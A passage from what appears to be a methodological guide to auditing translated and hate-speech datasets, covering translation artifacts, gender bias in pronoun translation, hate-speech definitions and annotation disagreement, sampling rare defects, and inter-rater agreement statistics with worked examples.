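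### Flattened style

Translationese often comes from following the source too closely. For example, a Spanish translation of an English text might read *María llegó tarde. Ella había perdido el tren. Ella tomó un taxi* ("María arrived late. She had missed the train. She took a taxi"). The translation copies the pronoun that English needs, but a Spanish writer would normally leave out *ella* because the context shows who is meant. Each sentence is grammatical, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time has no error to mark.

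Kunz nevertheless found that the effect on a model can be measurable. Auditors can detect the pattern in a dataset by counting such pronouns per thousand words and comparing the rate with that in Spanish originals of the same genre.

Differences in register disappear in translation when the source language doesn't mark them. "Can you send me the file?" could be *Können Sie mir die Datei schicken?* between strangers or *Kannst du mir die Datei schicken?* between friends. Both are correct. If a translation system always chooses *Sie*, a dataset of a million conversations will contain none of the informal German that friends use with each other, and reviewers could still approve every line. Counting how often *du* and *Sie* appear would reveal the problem in minutes.

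Dialect is harder to recover, because translation systems mostly produce the standard language and the source material may not require anything else. In *Global MMLU*, only about 2% of the culture-dependent questions involved dialect. Dialect is also rare in natively written exams. Of 477 such questions for which Thellmann and colleagues had a clear human verdict, three depended mainly on dialect. Adding dialect to a dataset would therefore take conversations, fiction or other informal writing, rather than replacing translated exams with local ones.

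### Gender defaults

Turkish uses the pronoun *o* for both "he" and "she", so a system translating into English often has to choose a pronoun without evidence of the person's gender. Murat and colleagues show Google Translate translating *O bir doktor ve o bir hemşire* as "He is a doctor, and she is a nurse".

Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, measured such choices using 3,950 short scenarios they built in Azerbaijani, Estonian, Finnish, Indonesian, Persian and Turkish, whose pronouns don't mark gender. A typical scenario introduces Sally and Adam as rivals, then says that the pronoun *o* runs faster, without showing which of them it refers to.

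| System | "He", ambiguous sentences | "She", ambiguous sentences | "He" to "she" in sentences about leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 75% | 19% | 5.9 to 1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 22% | 4.3 to 1 |
| NLLB, smaller version | 47% | 46% | not reported |

In other scenarios, the context showed which pronoun was correct, for instance by saying that one person loves sport and that *o* wants to be an athlete. "He" and "she" were correct about equally often, but Google Translate used "he" 85% of the time and got only 55% of these sentences right, compared with 89% for GPT-4. NLLB, an open translation model that looked fair on the ambiguous sentences, left out part of the text in about 28% of the sentences with clear context.

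The test sentences may not be typical Turkish or Finnish, because GPT-4 wrote most of the English originals and people corrected Google Translate drafts to produce the versions in other languages. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023. The percentages therefore give auditors a reason to count pronouns in their own data, but what they find may differ.

A single "he" in the translation of an ambiguous sentence is arguably over-translation, because it adds a detail that the source lacks, but the harm comes from the total across many sentences. If auditors draw 100 ambiguous sentences at random and find "he" in 75 of the translations, the margin of error is about 8 points, so an even split in the full dataset is very unlikely. Errors are easier to judge when the source specifies gender. In an example from Murat and colleagues, DeepL translated a French sentence that identified a supportive partner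 as a woman into a Russian sentence about a man. This is a plain mistranslation, and it also erases a same-sex couple.

Correcting a gender default in translation can introduce another fault. Zahraei and Emami trained an older model, mBART-50, on examples in which "one" replaces an ambiguous pronoun. Its use of neutral pronouns in sentences open to stereotyping rose from under 1% to 93%. But it produced unnatural English such as "Sally and Adam are rivals. One runs faster", and its general translation quality fell slightly.

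### Hostility lost and added

Translation can also remove or create an insult. WinoQueer is an English test made of paired sentences. One states a hostile stereotype about LGBTQ people, and the other makes the same claim about straight people. A model that regularly assigns a higher probability to the sentence about LGBTQ people has probably learned the stereotype.

Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, translated all 45,540 pairs with Google Translate and then corrected the translations by hand and with scripts. Google Translate had rendered "queer" as *seltsam* ("strange") roughly 8,000 times and "straight" as *gerade*, as in a straight line, roughly 10,000 times. They changed 64% of the translations, but this is not an error rate, because they also replaced English first names with German ones.

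A German sentence about the sins of strange people isn't hate speech under any ordinary definition, since it no longer has a target. If it were in a dataset for training a hate-speech filter, a harmless sentence would be labeled "hateful". Translating "straight" as *gerade*, which means geometrically straight, can distort a bias test. A model may prefer the stereotype about queer people simply because the sentence it is paired with is bad German. The test would then show a prejudice that the model may not have.

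When translation adds hostility, the cause is often a word that is harmless in one place and offensive in another. *Rapariga* means "girl" in Portugal but can mean "prostitute" in parts of Brazil. A translation system that tends to use European Portuguese could therefore put an insult into a Brazilian children's story.

To look for both problems, auditors can search the source and the translation, using a separate list of slurs and group names for each language. A person should read any item with a hit in only one language. For example, if the German word *seltsam* ("strange") is translated as "queer", only the English search will produce a hit. As with any keyword search, auditors also need to check a random sample of items with no hits.

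### Why automatic checks pass these faults

Auditors who can't read a language sometimes use back-translation, in which they have software translate the text back into the original language and then compare the result with the source. This catches gross errors but can miss subtler ones. For example, *gerade* goes back into English as "straight", the same word as in the source, and the mistaken *saa tisa* from the earlier Swahili example could return as "nine o'clock" and look correct. The Spanish text with too many pronouns would come back almost word for word, so the method can favour translationese.

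Back-translation can flag correct translations as wrong. "She is a doctor" correctly becomes *O bir doktor* in Turkish, but *o* can mean "he" or "she", so the sentence may come back as "He is a doctor". That error arose in the translation back into English.

Automatic scores have related weaknesses. BLEU, an older measure, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference version. In the Tibetan project, Google Translate scored 23.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34.8. BLEU ranked the better system higher, but a score of 34.8 gave no indication that experts would reject seven items in ten.

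Newer programs such as xCOMET-XXL estimate translation quality from the meaning of the text and need no reference translation. Thellmann and colleagues used xCOMET-XXL to compare three versions of MMLU. In all five languages tested, DeepL's unedited output scored higher than a version that people had edited. The scores don't show whether DeepL's translation was better, perhaps because the edited version started from Google Translate, or whether the program gives higher scores to a style of phrasing that human editors remove.

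A more basic limitation is that scoring items one at a time cannot detect patterns across a dataset, for example that three quarters of the ambiguous pronouns are "he", or that nobody ever says *du*.

### Reading one text or both

Human reviewers also miss different things depending on what they have in front of them. The examples so far suggest roughly this pattern:

| Fault | Reader of the translation alone | Reader of both texts |
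|---|---|---|
| Stopping time for stopping distance | Likely to miss it, because the sentence makes sense | Likely to catch it |
| A missing clause | Likely to miss it | Likely to catch it |
| *Gerade* for "straight" | Notices nonsense but may not know the cause | Catches it and can correct it |
| "He" for an ambiguous *o* | Has no way to know | Catches it if the rubric mentions it |
| *Öffneten Feuer* | Likely to catch it | May accept it because the English explains it |
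| Repeated *ella* | Likely to notice it in a longer passage | May accept it because it matches the English |

If the budget allows two reviewers per item, they should do different jobs rather than both compare the translation with the source. One reads only the translation, in passages long enough to show recurring patterns, and the other checks it against the source. The auditors should report the two results separately. Disagreement between the reviewers does not suggest carelessness, because they were looking for different faults.

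### When translated data is good enough

Translation remains the only affordable way to get large amounts of many kinds of data in most languages. It also produces the same items in every language, so developers can compare a model's performance in Tibetan and Chinese without worrying that the Tibetan questions were harder. Gao and colleagues give both reasons for translating existing tests, and add that annotated Tibetan text and people qualified to write it are scarce.

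Translation loses more in some subjects than in others. Thellmann and colleagues ran 29 models on DeepL's translations of MMLU and on tests that people had written in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian or Swedish. For school and university subjects, the translated and native tests ranked the models very similarly, with a rank correlation of up to 0.89. At 0.89, about 19 of every 20 pairs of models are in the same order on both tests. For a test of facts about Sweden, the correlation was 0.51, which means about three in four pairs were in the same order, compared with half by chance.

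Strong models tend to do well on everything, so the team also checked whether the translated score helped predict the native one after accounting for a model's size and its reading ability in the language. It clearly helped in four of seven comparisons, was borderline in two, and gave no significant benefit on the test of Swedish facts. That test was the only one in which models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, which may explain part of the difference.

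For training data, this suggests translating material that is much the same everywhere, such as arithmetic or anatomy, and commissioning local writers for law, customs, humour and insults. This suggestion extrapolates from the study, which compared tests and did not train any models.

Morch and Braun surveyed 103 queer German speakers about stereotypes they had met, and turned 430 reported experiences into 387 sentence pairs. On the corrected translation of WinoQueer, eight models rated the stereotypical sentence as more likely in 49.3% of pairs on average, close to the 50% that would suggest no bias. On the new German pairs, the average was 56.3%. The largest rise was in German BERT, which was trained only on German and went from 56% to 83%. This fits the idea that a translated test covers American stereotypes and misses German ones.

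The two sets also cover different groups in different proportions, but this does not easily explain the rise. Non-binary people feature far more in the German set and had the lowest score in it, and scores rose for seven of the nine groups in both sets. The survey's small size is a more serious worry, and three of the eight models showed less bias on the German pairs.

The survey produced fewer than one pair for every hundred in the translated set, so local writing on this scale can't replace translation. A few hundred natively written items could still give auditors a baseline. A panel can use them to find out how often Spanish writers use *ella* and German writers use *du*, and which insults people actually hear, then look for the same things in the translated data.

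## Judging hate speech

Reviewers judging hate speech have only the text and a definition, whereas they can check a date against an archive and a translation against its source. The choice of definition can change the defect rate severalfold.

### One sentence under three definitions

*From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a 2019 United Nations definition of hate speech to select datasets for a survey. The definition covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or "other identity factor".

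In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets, counting a tweet as hateful if it promotes violence or directly attacks, abuses or threatens people because of a characteristic such as gender or race. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) looked for toxicity, meaning language "typically considered offensive, threatening or harmful". This includes profanity, bullying and pornography as well as hate speech.

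One German tweet in HateDay translates as "Greens are vermin". HateDay classes it as hateful because its annotators count political groups as possible targets. Under the UN definition, a reviewer has to decide whether supporting a party is an "identity factor", and she could reasonably say it isn't. Under the toxicity definition, the tweet probably counts regardless of its target, but so does a lot of ordinary swearing.

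Counting hate against political groups as hate speech greatly raises the German rate. About 1.0% of the German tweets were hateful, and 66% of those were political hate. A panel that followed the same rule but left out political groups would report a rate of about 0.3%.

In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 hate speech datasets and found no definition of hate speech for 17% of them. Another 53% borrowed a definition and 30% wrote their own. Borrowed definitions can go out of date. Meta and X, for example, have both changed their policies on transphobic speech, so an audit should print its definition in full instead of citing a platform's current rules. Even a detailed definition leaves doubtful cases. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out that experts can disagree even about criminal law, though it adds that nearly everyone agrees on many messages.

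### What only looks like hate speech

Much of the work is recognising text that resembles hate speech. The table applies HateDay's rule to examples from that study, Bell and colleagues, and *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). The counter-speech and reclaimed-slur examples are invented.

| Kind of text | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt" | Offensive |
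| Insult to one person | "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" | Offensive |
| Mention of a group | "He was a very bad person, killed many Jews" | Neutral |
| Quotation | A tweet asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans" | Neutral |
| Counter-speech | "Anyone who calls refugees vermin should be ashamed" | Neutral |
| Reclaimed slur | A gay man jokingly uses a slur for himself | Depends on who is speaking |
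| Prejudice in polite words | "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" | Arguably hateful |

Reviewers can decide most of these cases by asking whether the text attacks people as members of a group and whether the writer endorses the attack. They should record both answers so that an adjudicator can see which question the panel disagreed on.

Confusing offence with hate can easily distort a count of hate speech, because offence is much more common. In HateDay, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and by 19 to 1 in Portuguese. A reviewer of the Portuguese tweets who caught every hateful one but labelled one in 19 offensive tweets as hateful would double the reported rate of hate speech.

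Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge, because the same words can be friendly from one speaker and hateful from another. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's networks in AI research labeled posts containing a slur for their own community, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which is read much like kappa), was at most 0.33 on whether the use was derogatory and between 0.05 and 0.18 on what kind of reclamation, if any, the post showed. The annotators had no training and saw neither the author's profile nor the conversation, so training and more context might have increased agreement. But some disagreements came from differences in what the annotators knew. One took a post about a "lemonade moment" to be about Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

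The annotators also said whether they would want each post reported if its author belonged to the community and if the author did not. For the slurs against Black and gay people, they generally wanted fewer posts reported when the author belonged to the community. A rubric should therefore specify what reviewers should assume about an unknown author, or include a code for "depends on the speaker". Otherwise reviewers will make their own assumptions without recording them.

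### A rule to apply or an opinion to record

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of rubric. Reviewers using a prescriptive rubric apply one set definition, whatever they personally think, while those using a descriptive rubric give their own view.

Sixty annotators were randomly divided into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

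| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given a short definition disagreed as much as if they had been asked for their opinion. The guidelines reduced the disagreement, presumably because they covered how to handle the kinds of text in the previous table. An audit with only a one-sentence definition is therefore probably reporting its reviewers' opinions, even if its verdicts are described as objective.

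A prescriptive audit can measure what share of a dataset breaks a stated rule. High agreement among reviewers shows that they understood the rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule is good, since 20 people could apply a bad rule just as consistently. Because the rule is stated, though, outsiders can read it and object to it.

A descriptive audit can show how a population divides over an item if the reviewers represent that population. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens or even hundreds of people per item. To calculate a defect rate, someone must also decide how many objections make an item defective. Low agreement may reflect real differences of opinion, so the organisers can't use it to judge the reviewers' work.

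Most audits of training data need the prescriptive kind, because somebody has to decide which items to remove. HateDay is a good example to follow. Its 36 annotators, three for each language or country, practised on batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7. They were then unanimous on 93.4% of tweets. But they disagreed on the other 6.6%, which is more than nine times the share of tweets that were hateful (0.7%). Many of those disagreements may have been about offensive tweets, but a different rule for settling them could still have changed the hate speech rate considerably.

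### How much depends on the reviewer

The early evidence came from comparing groups of annotators. Waseem's 2016 study found, as mentioned earlier, that trained amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did. Röttger and colleagues note that Waseem recruited feminist activists alongside crowd workers. The two groups probably differ in their politics as well as their knowledge, so the comparison can't show that expertise alone caused the difference in labelling.

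In 2019, a team led by Sap found that, in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, the probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" (0.42) but hardly with "hate speech" (−0.06). The collection had started from a list of hate terms, so it may have contained unusually many African American English tweets with reclaimed slurs or swear words. But annotators also marked significantly fewer African American English tweets as offensive when the team told them about the dialect.

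*Annotators with Attitudes* then examined whose judgements were responsible. In its first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, much as in an ordinary labelling project.

Annotators' beliefs mattered more than their race. In the first study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57, or about a third of the variation). Black participants rated those posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). For posts in African American English, the annotator's race made no significant difference. Röttger and colleagues nevertheless cite this research as showing that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Conservative annotators did rate such posts as more racist, but the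 link was very weak in the first study and clearer in the second, where the posts could also contain vulgar words.

Whether a word is hateful can also depend on where it is used. *From Languages to Geographies* gives the example of "Paki", a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in the UK. A reviewer in Karachi and another in Birmingham could give opposite verdicts and both be right about local usage. The survey traced the locations of people who wrote about 50,000 tweets in English hate speech datasets and found that the US and UK were heavily over-represented. It could locate the writers of only 8% of the posts in those datasets, and the datasets systematically lacked information about where their annotators came from.

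Recent work confirms that groups differ on average, but it casts doubt on predicting a person's verdict from their group. *Are we chasing ghosts?* analysed four datasets and found that gender and race consistently helped to explain why annotators split into opposing camps. The splits were wider between groups that were further apart, such as the irreligious and the very religious. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict individual annotators' labels on five tasks. Demographic details improved the predictions, but mostly by helping the models to learn the habits of particular annotators. The models learned little about how groups label text. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, concludes that identity effects depend on the task and warns against inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average.

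These findings are compatible. Black participants rated anti-Black posts about 0.3 standard deviations higher than white participants did. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time. A study of 641 people can detect that difference, but a participant's race is a poor predictor of their individual rating.

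It makes little sense for a panel of three to include one member of a community and treat her verdict as the community's. Members are still useful for their knowledge of, say, a dialect or current insults, which organisers can test directly. Organisers can also ask reviewers a few questions about their attitudes to free speech and racism, as Sap and colleagues did with single questions in their second study. Even basic facts about reviewers are often missing, and 78 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined gave no annotator demographics.

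### Settling disagreement or keeping it

Researchers disagree about what to do when reviewers still differ. Some consider the disagreement mostly noise, because reviewers misread posts, get tired or have vague instructions. A project that has to keep or delete each item also needs one answer. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports this view, since detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement.

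People who want to keep the disagreement reply that the guidelines changed what the annotators did without changing what they believed. A majority vote can also discard the best-informed judgment. If a post uses a coded insult that only the targeted minority recognises, and only one of three reviewers belongs to that minority, the other two will outvote that reviewer and the post will be labelled harmless.

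The other side can answer that a lone flag may equally be a mistake, and a small panel cannot tell which. *Are we chasing ghosts?* offers some support for this. In two datasets with about five annotators per comment, it tried every possible grouping of the annotators and still found splits that no grouping could explain. In two others, with at least 70 annotators per comment, some grouping could always explain the split. The study suggests that five annotators may include nobody from the group responsible for the split, but the comments in the datasets with more annotators were also less divisive.

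It is better for an audit to settle on a final verdict and keep the individual judgements. The final verdicts give a defect rate under the stated voting rule, and the individual judgements let someone else recalculate it under a different one. Before settling a split, the adjudicator should ask the dissenter for a reason. The other panel members can check a reason such as "this number is a neo-Nazi code", but they may not be able to check "it felt hostile".

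Bell and colleagues reviewed 1,954 audio clips in English and Spanish. Three annotators per language first judged the clips separately. Each then checked the majority verdicts and flagged any she disputed, and the three discussed those together. They used "Cannot say" when they agreed that a clip couldn't be judged without more context, and "No consensus" when they still disagreed after discussion. The distinction is useful because more context might resolve the "Cannot say" cases but may not resolve the "No consensus" ones.

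Among Wang and colleagues' 135 datasets, 48 used a simple majority to resolve disagreements, only eight used meetings, and nine left out the disputed items. Leaving them out is a particularly bad choice for an audit because it removes the difficult cases and can bias the defect rate in either direction.

### When almost nothing is hateful

Hate speech is rare in ordinary text. At HateDay's average rate of 0.7%, a random sample of 400 tweets would contain about three hateful ones, and people quarrel more on Twitter than in most other sources.

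The audit of UPDESH, the Microsoft dataset for Indian languages described earlier, shows how little an audit can establish about hate speech. Chitale and colleagues report that human annotators flagged one of 500 samples (0.2%) for problematic content. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The team also reports that only 27 of 10,000 ratings were zero, the lowest score. But those ratings covered qualities such as fluency and coherence as well as toxicity, so they are weak evidence about hate speech.

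GPT-4o scored the same material, and its toxicity ratings agreed with the human ones 96–98% of the time. Agreement was only 45–60% on fluency and on whether a simulated speaker stayed in character. The high agreement on toxicity may not mean that the model judges it reliably. If people found toxicity about as rarely as they found problematic content, a program that rated every item non-toxic would agree with them about 99.8% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did.

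The high agreement therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o can recognise abuse in Assamese or Malayalam, because it had almost no abuse to recognise. Chitale and colleagues themselves say that they expected toxic items to be rare or absent, since the data came from harmless prompts and topics. That is a good reason to believe the dataset is mostly clean, and arguably a better one than the agreement figure. (Rarity causes problems for kappa too, as the next section explains.)

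### Looking where hate is likely

The usual solution is targeted sampling, also called enrichment. Of Wang and colleagues' 135 datasets, 73 were built by searching for keywords, 26 by collecting posts sent to likely targets of hate speech or appearing on pages likely to contain it, 25 by following particular users, and seven by using scores from software.

Enrichment can greatly increase the share of hate speech in a sample. *Hate Lingo* (2018) filtered tweets by known hate phrases, and annotators labelled 95.6% of a sample from the result as hate speech. That share is well over 100 times HateDay's average, but it applies only to tweets that passed the filter. Keywords alone may not achieve this precision. *Peer to Peer Hate* (2018) found that carefully chosen phrases still let in harmless tweets, and added a classifier to remove them.

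The weighting described earlier recovers the true rate if auditors also sample the items the classifier ranked low. Suppose the classifier scores a million posts, and the panel reads 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring posts and 1,000 of the rest.

| Part of the dataset | Posts | Read | Hateful | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| All others | 990,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 4,950 |
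| Whole dataset | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 205 | 6,950 |

Dividing 205 by 2,000 gives a rate of 10%, while the weighted estimate is 0.7%. The panel found nearly all its examples among the high-scoring posts, but most of the estimated hate speech is among the lower-scoring posts. The estimate for the lower-scoring posts is also the least certain, because five cases in 1,000 are compatible with about 1,600 to 11,600 hateful posts. A poor classifier widens the uncertainty but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the panel samples both groups at random.

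The available classifiers performed poorly on real data when HateDay tested them in 2024. It measured average precision, which reaches 100% if a classifier ranks every hateful tweet above every other tweet. Scores averaged 87.2% on short test cases written for the purpose, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on random tweets. One reason is that about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Newer models may well do better, but auditors should still test them on a random sample, because a sample enriched with hate speech can make a classifier look far better than it is.

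### Coded language and missing context

Enrichment also favours hate speech that people already know how to search for. Wang and colleagues give the example of antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often use no slur but accuse a hidden group of controlling the world. A keyword list would miss them, and so might a reviewer who doesn't know the allusion. Panels can ask people who study or belong to the targeted group for a dated list of current codes. Someone who knows the codes should also read the random sample of unmarked text.

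Some hate speech can be recognized only in context. One reply in HateDay reads "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", and whether it is hateful depends on the tweet it answers. Context can also show that a text is not hateful. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* describes a post that contained the n-word because it paraphrased song lyrics, but the toxicity-scoring service Perspective API could not detect the paraphrase. Reviewers should therefore see the surrounding paragraph or conversation. If the dataset no longer contains it, they need a "Cannot say" option, and the auditors should report how often reviewers used it.

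### Smaller languages

Reviewers have far fewer hate speech datasets to draw on in other languages than in English. Wang and colleagues found datasets in only 36 languages, with by far the most in English, and saw no decline in its dominance. *From Languages to Geographies*, however, found that among eight large languages, the English share of datasets fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. The two surveys used different search methods and covered different languages, which may explain the contradiction. Some non-English datasets are also hard to obtain. Half of the Indonesian datasets in the second survey could not be retrieved.

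Software was weaker in these languages as well. In HateDay, average precision was 23.1% for five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Part of that gap probably reflects how rare hateful tweets are in each language, because a classifier that ranked tweets at random would score about 1.0% in German and 0.3% in Indonesian, the share of tweets that are hateful. All eight are major languages. For a language such as Dinka or Kikuyu, a panel may have no classifier and no list of slurs, and would then have to compile a list with native speakers before it could enrich a sample. Translating an English list is a poor substitute because translation can remove insults or create new ones.

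### What the work does to reviewers

At HateDay's rate, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random tweets will see about seven hateful ones, compared with more than 950 if the tweets come from a filter like the one in *Hate Lingo*. Enrichment saves reading time by concentrating hateful tweets, and the people best qualified to judge them are often their targets. Sap and colleagues note that content moderation can cause moderators significant psychological harm.

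Only nine of the papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers. These papers describe measures such as letting people leave at any time, offering mental health support, and holding briefings and regular check-ins. Organisers can also mix enriched items with ordinary ones and limit reviewers' daily hours. This also helps the data, because reviewers who read only abuse all morning may become desensitised to it.

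Withdrawal can also bias the verdicts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* gave its annotators two weeks, encouraged breaks and let them stop whenever they liked. Of the 54 people who filled in its first survey, 21 finished the task. Many of the others may have been busy, but if the people most hurt by slurs are the most likely to leave, the remaining panel will be more tolerant of slurs than the community it came from.

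Some people stay but skip items. One annotator in that study did not want to judge posts with slurs against groups she didn't belong to. Reviewers should be free to skip such posts, and the form should record skipped items separately so that nobody later counts them as harmless.

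## Measuring whether the audit can be trusted

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. If two people check the paragraph about the Anglo-Zanzibar War against the same faulty web page, both will approve the wrong sultan's name, and their verdicts will count as agreement on any measure. Agreement can be calculated from the reviewers' verdicts alone, but measuring the accuracy of those verdicts takes outside evidence, such as items with known defects. SMOL's three raters, for example, reached a kappa above 0.8, which suggests that they used the grades in much the same way but not that they found all the errors.

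### Two reviewers and 500 items

Suppose two reviewers separately read the same 500 posts for hate speech. Each flags six, but only two of those are the same.

| | Second reviewer flags it | Second reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First reviewer passes it | 4 | 490 | 494 |
| Total | 6 | 494 | 500 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which both give the same verdict, here (2 + 490)/500, or 98.4%. Two people who flagged six posts each at random would also agree on most posts, simply because both would pass nearly everything. Kappa and AC1 both allow for this with the same formula:

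(pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The measures differ in how they estimate pₑ.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged posts at random at her own usual rate. Both reviewers flag 1.2% of posts, so by chance they would both flag a post with probability 0.012 × 0.012 and both pass it with probability 0.988 × 0.988. These sum to an expected agreement, pₑ, of 0.9763. The observed agreement is 0.984, so kappa is (0.984 − 0.9763)/(1 − 0.9763), or about 0.33.

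Gwet's AC1 assumes that reviewers guess on only some items, and it estimates that share from how evenly the verdicts are split. If π is the average flag rate, chance agreement is pₑ = 2π(1 − π). This is 0.5 when half the verdicts are flags but only 0.024 here, so AC1 is (0.984 − 0.024)/(1 − 0.024), or 0.98.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed share of disagreements, 8/500 or 0.016. Dₑ is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of 1,000, which contains 12 flags, will differ. This is 2 × 12 × 988/(1,000 × 999), or 0.0237, so alpha is again about 0.33. Alpha also works with three or more reviewers, missing verdicts and graded scales.

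Agreement on flagged items is twice the number of shared flags divided by the two reviewers' total number of flags, 2 × 2/(6 + 6), or 0.33. It leaves out the 490 posts that both reviewers passed. The F1 score for translation errors is calculated the same way, with one reviewer as the reference.

### Why rare defects drive the measures apart

The reviewers disagreed on eight of the 500 posts. Kappa compares this with the roughly 12 disagreements expected if two people each flagged six posts at random, and eight is only a third fewer than 12. AC1 compares the same eight with an expected 488, so they barely lower the score. If the reviewers had disagreed on eight posts but each flagged half of the total, kappa and AC1 would both have been 0.97.

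Supporters of AC1 consider kappa unfair to good reviewers of clean data, since passing 490 sound posts is also correct work. That is a reasonable point if the audit is meant to certify that most of the data is fine. It is less reasonable if the audit is meant to find defects, as a reviewer who flags nothing at all would show:

| Measure | The two reviewers above | If the second reviewer flags nothing |
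|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.33 | about 0 |
| Agreement on flagged items | 0.33 | 0 |

Percentage agreement and AC1 both go up when one reviewer stops working. The same weakness affects the high agreement on toxicity in UPDESH.

Kappa is also unreliable when defects are rare, because it then depends on a handful of verdicts. If the second reviewer had flagged one more of the posts the first reviewer flagged, kappa would have been 0.45. If she had missed one of the two they both flagged, it would have been 0.17. A low kappa can also have more than one cause. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts looked for writing flaws in 85 exam questions. Kappa was 0.75 for negatively worded questions, which are easy to recognise. For several rarer or more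 subjective flaws it was low or negative, although percentage agreement was moderate to high. Without the counts, a reader can't tell whether the experts disagreed badly or had too few flaws to agree on.

When defects are less rare, the agreement measures tend to have closer values. *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research* compares an anatomy expert's ratings of factual accuracy with those of ChatGPT o1-preview, both made against textbook answers. Percentage agreement was 80.0%, kappa was 0.65 and Gwet's coefficient was 0.77.

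Some audits report how often a panel reached consensus, but this figure can be misleading. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, three experts answered multiple-choice questions about 24 papers on microbes and cancer. At least two of them agreed on 92% of 336 answers, but alpha was 0.34. The paper explains that with so few raters, one differing answer greatly affects alpha, and it switches to measures of its own. The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because at least two of three people must agree on a yes/no question, and at least two will agree 78% of the time if all three guess among three options.

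Auditors can avoid most of these problems by publishing the four counts in the first table, from which anyone can calculate every measure. If they report only one figure for a rare defect, agreement on flagged items is the easiest to understand, and kappa will usually be close to it.

### Defects that both reviewers missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Auditors can use this method, called capture-recapture, by treating the two reviewers as two catches. If the first finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂, and m are the same, the estimated total is:

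N = n₁ × n₂/m = 6 × 6/2 = 18

The second reviewer found two of the first reviewer's six defects, which is a third of them. If she also found a third of all the defects, there are 18 in total, because she found six. The two reviewers found ten different defects between them, so they would have missed eight.

With only two shared flags, the estimate is very rough. It would be 12 with three shared flags and 36 with one. It also tends to be too high in small samples, and the usual correction, named after the statistician Douglas Chapman, is:

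N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = 7 × 7/3 − 1 ≈ 15.3

This suggests the reviewers missed about five defects. The standard error is 4.7, so they could easily have missed none or more than a dozen.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes reviewers miss defects only by chance. Suppose the 500 posts also contain 30 that use a neo-Nazi number code neither reviewer knows. The reviewers will flag the same posts as before, so the simple formula will still give 18 when the true total is 48. The estimate can be too low even if the reviewers have some chance of finding every defect. Suppose there are ten obvious defects that each reviewer has a 50% chance of catching, and 30 subtle ones that each has a 1-in-30 chance of catching. The expected counts then give an estimate of about 14, although there are 40 defects. Reviewers who share training, sources and background are likely to miss the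 same things, so auditors should usually treat the result as a minimum.

That holds only if the flags are real defects. If two of the four posts that each reviewer flagged alone turn out to be harmless, each reviewer has found four real defects, two of them shared, and the simple estimate drops from 18 to eight. Adjudication should therefore come before estimation. The reviewers also need to have done the same task. If one read only a translation and the other compared it with the source, their flags would overlap less, and the estimate would include many missed defects that don't exist.

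### Testing reviewers on known answers

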